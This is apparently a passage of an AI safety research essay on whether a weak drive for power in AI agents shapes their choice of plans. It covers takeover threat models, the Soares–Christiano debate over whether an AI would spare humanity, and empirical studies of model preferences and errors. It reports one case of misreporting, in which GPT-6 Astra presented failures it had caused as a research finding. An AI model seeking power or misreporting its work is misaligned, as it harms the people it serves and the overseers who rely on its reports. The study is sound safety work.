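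With exact estimates, both routes would have a total of 3, and the program's tie-breaking rule would decide between them. Programmers mostly choose such rules for speed. Fukunaga (2026), in *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau*, compared nine common rules and proved that none is fastest in general. On one small grid, the search examines 10 states if it breaks ties in favor of older states and 27 if it favors newer ones, and swapping the grid's rows and columns reverses the result. All nine rules find a plan with the lowest total, but when several plans share that total, a rule chosen for speed may decide which one the user gets.

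Frank, Paredes and colleagues, in *Bias in Planning Algorithms*, call a planner biased unless it returns every solution with equal probability, so a deterministic program that returns one plan is biased whenever several solutions exist. They describe an unbiased method, listing all the plans and drawing one at random, but it can take exponential time. They also argue that the bias is smaller if we compare properties of plans instead of the plans themselves. For a weak drive for power, the relevant property might be access.

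If the agent maximizes U + λP, the order in which it searches plans only breaks ties in that sum, so any drive with a positive weight takes precedence over search order. Search order matters much more if the agent stops at the first good plan, because a drive can't lead the agent to choose a plan it never considers.

Language models behave somewhat similarly. In *Many Solutions, One Answer*, Hou and Tang (2026) gave six models logic puzzles with several correct solutions and asked for any one of them. Each model mostly repeated one solution per puzzle, and any two models' most common solutions matched on 63 to 91 per cent of one set of puzzles, compared with about 30 per cent by chance. The most common solution was often the one that a search would reach first if it filled in the most constrained item first and tried values in the order listed. Reversing that order in the puzzle raised the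 share of answers matching the newly predicted solution by more than 40 percentage points in the three models tested.

The models could still find the other solutions. When Hou and Tang added facts that left only one solution possible, these three models found it at least 95 per cent of the time, even when they had rarely given it before. So a model that can reach more plans won't necessarily choose more varied ones. Hou and Tang don't claim that the models search in this order internally, and much of the models' behaviour looked like random choice.

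Other habits depend on how the options are labeled or ordered. When no option was better, *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026) found that one version of Cohere Command chose the label RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, while Grok 3 chose the first option in all 50. In *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), AI shoppers nearly always took the first of two identical products at the same price, but a price difference limited this habit. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) likewise found that such effects changed investment choices only when the models were nearly indifferent. A weak drive for power would matter in these same choices. A preference for the first option can hide that drive in any single choice, but the preference should cancel out over many choices if the order is random.

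### A trillionth of kindness

Kindness is a much-discussed example of a weak drive. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that a powerful AI with no concern for humans would destroy them while using the Earth's resources. Horses survived the arrival of engines because some people like horses. Soares thinks humans would similarly survive only if the AI enjoyed having them around more than anything else it could make from the same matter.

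The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied that a powerful AI would give up very little by sparing humanity. He guessed that killing everyone would gain it between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources, mainly because keeping the Earth habitable might delay its expansion by about a month. With so little to gain, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A trillionth of humanity's own resources is about $100 a year, and Christiano thinks people would spend far more than that on all sorts of aims, including respect for gods they doubt exist.

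Christiano also gave reasons to expect some kindness. Humans care a little about what weaker creatures want, and they are the only example we have of minds this intelligent. A mind with many messy preferences is more likely to have a kind one among them, and there is almost no selection pressure against a preference that uses so few resources. AI systems also learn from human writing and work in settings that reward appearing kind. Christiano found one counterargument compelling, which is that evolution shaped humans before they were very clever, while developers keep training AI systems as they become cleverer. But this would remove kindness only if kindness were a disadvantage in training.

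Soares granted that people alive today would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI used a trillionth of its resources to satisfy their preferences in exactly the right way. He doubted that a weak kindness would have that aim. An AI might grant every wish without safeguards, so that only the most careful people avoided harm. It might also prefer another use for the same resources. Soares said he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish grow into creatures that understood friendship.

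The fish example is a case of competition between weak drives. Suppose an AI could do three things with the Earth, and count the cost of sparing people as 1:

| Use of the Earth | Resources | Kindness | Other tastes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it apart for materials | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Leave people as they are | −1 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| Alter people to suit its tastes | −1 | 4 | 2 | 5 |

The AI values kindness five times as much as the resources it gives up by sparing people, yet it alters them. It would still do so if sparing people took fewer resources, because that would be true whether or not it altered them. Christiano's point about resources explains why the AI wouldn't take the Earth apart, but it doesn't show what the AI would do with the people it spared.

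Christiano answered that ordinary kindness takes account of objections. Somebody who wants to help a creature will usually try something else if they learn that it hates the proposed help. If altering people against their will scored below 3 for kindness, the AI in the table would leave them alone. Soares replied that people might agree to every step of a change and still end up with a result they would have rejected at the outset. So they disagree about what a weak kindness would be sensitive to, and arguing about its weight can't settle that.

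*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to a later book by Yudkowsky and Soares, warns that an AI's other preferences could compete with a wish to preserve humans. People who want to conserve nature might still remove its most agonising parasites if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to edit them too. The supplement also warns that an AI may act humanely in training and behave differently once it has far more options. As Christiano argues, a more capable AI would give up less by sparing people, but it would also have more ways of sparing them, some of which may suit its other preferences better.

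Christiano put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent. *1/trillion kindness seems to directly imply a small utopia* lists reasons this might happen, which include wars during a takeover, spite, and aims that human survival would significantly hinder. Soares, in turn, came to give somewhat more weight to the possibility that an AI would keep people alive and warp them.

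### When the other goals are weak too

Thorstad objects to predictions of extreme power-seeking because agents with several goals won't pursue one regardless of what it does to the others, as with the bank robbery. Thorstad argues that an agent would disempower humanity only if it cared far too little about the harm, or if it valued something else so much that achievable amounts of it outweighed the harm. Thorstad calls the second case "rapid swamping" and finds no good argument that training will produce it. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to infect people with tumours to speed up the research. This shows that the model can recognise competing aims, but not how much weight they would have in its actions.

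The bank example works because Thorstad's scruples are strong. Suppose instead that an agent's only scruple is the dislike of interruptions, at 0.08 points per person, and its liking for access still has a weight of 0.1. If no plan interrupts more than 1,000 people, the scruple subtracts at most 80 points from any plan, and a gain of over 800 units of access outweighs it. An agent able to carry out plans with such gains would override its scruple, although both drives seemed equally weak when it was delivering reports.

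The dislike of interruptions restrains the agent more reliably if the harm grows with the agent's power. If every unit of access interrupts two people, the agent counts 0.16 points against it and only 0.1 in its favour, so the dislike of interruptions outweighs the liking for access at any scale. If every unit interrupts one person, the liking for access is stronger at any scale, ignoring any loss in U. Several weak goals therefore restrain an agent only if they include a large enough penalty for the harm done per unit of power. Plan E interrupts nobody, so the dislike of interruptions doesn't count against it.

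## What has been measured in AI models

Testing whether a weak drive has more scope to affect a model's choice of plan as AI models improve would require three measurements from the same models: how many good plans a model can reach, how many it considers before acting, and how consistently it ranks them. Evidence that stronger models reach and consider more good plans would support the argument from greater reach, while evidence that they rank plans more consistently would support the argument from finer discrimination. The closest studies measure one or two of these, on different models and tasks, and none tracks all three as capability grows.

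The studies also share a confound. Stronger models are usually larger, but their developers have often also trained them on different data, with more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning. A difference between a weak and a strong model may therefore come from their training rather than their capability.

### How consistently models rank outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested 23 language models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed a model two events at a time and made it answer A or B. They repeated each question with the options in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event. They measured capability by the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

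Models with higher scores were more decisive and less likely to have circular preferences, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. Choosing at random between each pair would produce a circle a quarter of the time, but the largest models produced one less than 1 per cent of the time. Stronger models seem to treat fewer pairs of events as equal, which fits the argument from finer discrimination.

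But greater consistency can also help a weak drive. Mazeika and colleagues assume that a model's utility for each event varies randomly around an average μ, with standard deviation σ. The chance that it chooses x over y is then

Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Suppose two plans tie on the task, and a slight liking for power raises the average utility of one of them by 0.1.

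| Standard deviation of each utility | Chance of choosing the plan with more power |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53% |
| 0.3 | 59% |
| 0.1 | 76% |
| 0.03 | 99% |

The preference for power is equally strong in every row, but the steadier model acts on it far more often. Less random variation leaves fewer apparent ties in U and makes P more reliable at settling those that remain.

The design makes it unclear how much of the trend reflects preferences. The models could not answer that two events were equally good, so indifference could show up only as an even split. A model that always answers A also produces an even split once the researchers swap the order. Grok 3 showed a similar habit in the experiment on labels, where it always chose the first option. Some of the apparent growth in decisiveness may therefore come from stronger models losing such habits. This is harder to rule out because MMLU also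 asks the model to pick a letter, so a model that handles lettered options well should do better on both tests.

The events also differ greatly from one another. A model that firmly prefers legal rights over a parrot may still be unable to distinguish between two plans whose task scores differ by a hundredth of a point.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether models name the option they rank highest when the question doesn't list any options. They asked, for example, which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named their highest-ranked option a little over 60 per cent of the time. A model that ranks listed options consistently can therefore still fail to name its top choice in answer to an open-ended question.

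The researchers also scored each event by how much power it would give an AI, and correlated these scores with the models' utilities. For power that doesn't involve force, the correlation was moderately high and didn't change with capability. For coercive power, it became strongly negative in larger models, though a few high-scoring models were exceptions. The steady correlation for non-coercive power is slight evidence that greater capability doesn't tend to remove a liking for power, since we might otherwise expect that correlation to fall. But the correlation includes every reason a model might have for preferring an event. In a separate test, larger models increasingly valued situations according to what they were likely to lead to. Some of the apparent liking for power may therefore come from valuing power as a means, which belongs in U.

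### Whether errors are systematic or random

A weak drive pushes an agent's choices in a constant direction, while apparent indifference scatters them. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, separated these two patterns in the errors of language models. They gave a model the same question at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance.

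Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on tasks including science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Since harder questions take more reasoning, they also compared long and short attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the long attempts, although these were about as accurate as the short ones.

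In the Qwen3 family, which goes up to 32 billion parameters, larger models' errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Comparing sizes within one family reduces the influence of differences in training, but the researchers call size an imperfect proxy for intelligence. They also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As these networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance.

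Variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the variance itself falls. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.30 and a variance of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.06 of each. Total error falls from 0.40 to 0.12, but error-incoherence rises from 25 to 50 per cent. The results are therefore compatible with steadily improving discrimination. They count against only the strong claim that capable agents soon stop making random choices, since a good deal of apparent indifference seems to remain on long and difficult tasks.

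Hägele and colleagues conclude that the failures of advanced AI systems may resemble industrial accidents more than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal. This is less reassuring about a weak drive, because the method can detect a drive only if it causes errors. In the software tasks, the score records which tests a repair passes. Two repairs that pass every test get the same score even if one gives the program much wider permissions, so a model that always chose the wider permissions would have no measured error.

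A small, consistent bias can also have a clear effect over many choices, even when each choice is noisy. The model in the top row of the table chooses the plan with more power about 53 per cent of the time, or about 5,280 times in 10,000 separate choices. An unbiased model would do so about 5,000 times, and would rarely exceed 5,100 by chance. This assumes that the choices are independent. In a long task, one random mistake can change everything that follows, and Hägele and colleagues point out that agents in the real world often cannot undo their actions.

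Averaging a model's answers, the usual way to reduce noise, wouldn't remove the drive either. When the researchers averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to a question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but bias stayed the same. Developers who make a model more reliable in this way may leave its weak drives with more influence over what it does. The researchers also warn that if the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias could dominate the error as models improve. A preference for power that training had rewarded would be a bias of this kind.

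### How varied the answers are

In *NoveltyBench*, Zhang, Diddee and colleagues (2025) gave 20 leading models requests with many acceptable answers. The models' answers varied much less than human writers' did, and within a family, larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones. If stronger models find more good plans, we might have expected their answers to become more varied.

*Creative Preference Optimization* (2025) uses an existing measure that groups a model's equivalent answers to a request and counts the groups. One of the requests is to roll an imaginary 20-sided die. Ten rolls of a fair die show about eight different numbers on average. If a model gives one number 90 per cent of the time and spreads the rest evenly over the other 19, ten answers contain about two different numbers on average.

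All 20 numbers are equally good answers, though, and the model can produce every one of them. A narrow sample therefore reflects something other than the request, such as a habit from training, rather than a small near-optimal set. Zhang and colleagues got more variety by having a model answer again with its earlier answers in view, so it must have had other answers to give. In Hou and Tang's logic puzzles, models readily found solutions they had seldom offered once the clues excluded the rest, which also suggests that models can reach more solutions than they usually give.

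Researchers also dispute how narrow the samples are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests. In its best-known example, many models' metaphors about time fell into two clusters. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) re-examined this example in several ways, including by labelling what each answer compared time to, and did not find two clusters.

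Schaeffer and colleagues also object to the original paper's baseline, which compared the similarity of answers to one request with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests. Any two metaphors about time will resemble each other more than either resembles a recipe, however inventive they are. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute much of the reported similarity to this, although some of the effect remains. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. Their findings weaken the evidence that models sample narrowly, which in any case did not measure how many good answers the models can reach.

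In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings of research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own recent papers. Reasoning models covered a wider range of ideas than models without extended reasoning, which kept proposing similar ones. This supports the argument that more capable agents can reach more options, at least for the number of ideas a model proposes. But reasoning models are also trained differently, so the comparison can't show whether the training or the longer thinking widened the range. Still, no model spontaneously proposed that an effect might not exist, which human scientists do more freely.

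In the same study, leading models agreed only weakly with the scientists about which ideas were good. A model with 14 billion parameters, trained on the scientists' ratings, beat the leading models by up to 27 per cent. Producing ideas and judging them can thus improve separately, and a small model may be a better judge than a much stronger one. However, the ratings are an imperfect guide to an idea's value, because the scientists favoured ideas that resembled their own.

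### Whether reinforcement learning narrows the search

In 2025, researchers debated whether reinforcement learning gives models new solutions or merely makes them repeat a few that already worked. Much of the debate concerned success within k attempts, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k tries. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent try, its chance of success within k is

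1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

Suppose an untrained model has a 10 per cent chance of solving each problem on any try. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on half of the problems and a 0.1 per cent chance on the others. On a single try, the trained model solves about 45 per cent of the problems, compared with 10 per cent for the untrained model. Within 100 tries, the untrained model solves practically all of them, while the trained model solves only about 55 per cent. One would expect this kind of reversal if training had narrowed the search.

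Even then, the model may not have lost the solutions, since the trained model in this example would solve more than 99 per cent of the problems with 5,000 tries. The measure also counts a problem as solved whether the model finds one solution or fifty, so it doesn't indicate how many good plans a weak drive would have to choose from. Nor does training have to narrow the choice among equally good solutions. A model trained with a penalty for changing its behaviour should keep its earlier odds between answers that earn the same reward.

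The effect of a weak drive depends on which solutions training makes rare. If the frequent ones all leave the agent with little access, the drive may have almost no chance to affect its choices in practice, even though the agent could reach better plans for P. If training has favoured solutions that bring more access, the agent will tend to choose them without comparing them with alternatives.

### How many plans a model considers

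The number of plans a model considers is harder to measure, because finished work doesn't show which alternatives the model rejected. The best evidence comes from long, open-ended tasks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and tended to rely on their first attempts.

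In an earlier round of the same project, six models each had one attempt at 11 tasks, with their own workspace and no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). A model could have drafted several versions before submitting one, but the design did not record whether any did. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models met 65 per cent of the requirements. The models did better at well-defined work such as coding, and they were better at suggesting research directions than at turning them into workable experiments. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

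More computing time doesn't necessarily lead a model to consider more plans. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an experiment that gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new training method. Sol achieved a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods, and Fable 5 achieved none. Both models reran nearly identical training runs, which tested the same plan repeatedly and allowed random variation to make a useless method look better. If the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 20 will look about 1.9 points better than average.

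*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes similar behaviour. Its two research agents gave up their most ambitious targets within the first day, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. When they received negative feedback, they added caveats to their findings and persisted with unpromising directions.

These results weaken the argument from greater reach for present models, since a drive for power can't favor plans the model never considers. The drive could still do harm by influencing which plan the model thinks of first. The evidence is limited to a few models and to research work, and it may soon be out of date because, as Owen and Bye note, recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

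The growth in what models can achieve is clearer in games. Mantell and Stewart report that in Slay the Spire, a deck-building strategy card game, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90 per cent of runs at the basic difficulty within six months. GPT-6 Astra won 98 per cent of runs at that difficulty and 17 per cent at the hardest, where top human players win an estimated 85 per cent.

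An agent cannot do better than win every game. At the basic difficulty, Astra could probably favor certain cards slightly and still win nearly every time. At the hardest difficulty, the same preference might well make it lose games it could have won. A model may therefore have plenty of room to act on a weak drive in one task and little in another. This is an inference from win rates, since nobody counted the different ways of winning.

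### Testing a weak drive directly

Answering the question requires varying the weight of a secondary preference together with the strength of the model, which the experiments on labels and shopping described earlier did not do.

Researchers could make that comparison with tasks built to have a known set of equally good plans, some of which leave the model with more access than others. They would use models of several sizes trained the same way, and give each a preference for access with a known weight. To measure reach, they could rule out all but one plan and see whether the model finds it. They could then allow every plan and record which ones the model considers, and finally show it pairs of plans to see how consistently it ranks them. By making the plans differ slightly in task score, they could also measure how much U the model gives up for access.

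Such an experiment would need about 2,500 independent choices to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a model that chooses the plan with more power 53 per cent of the time from one that does so half the time, at the usual 5 per cent significance level. *Instrumental Choices*, the benchmark of realistic computing jobs, averaged 168 runs per model.
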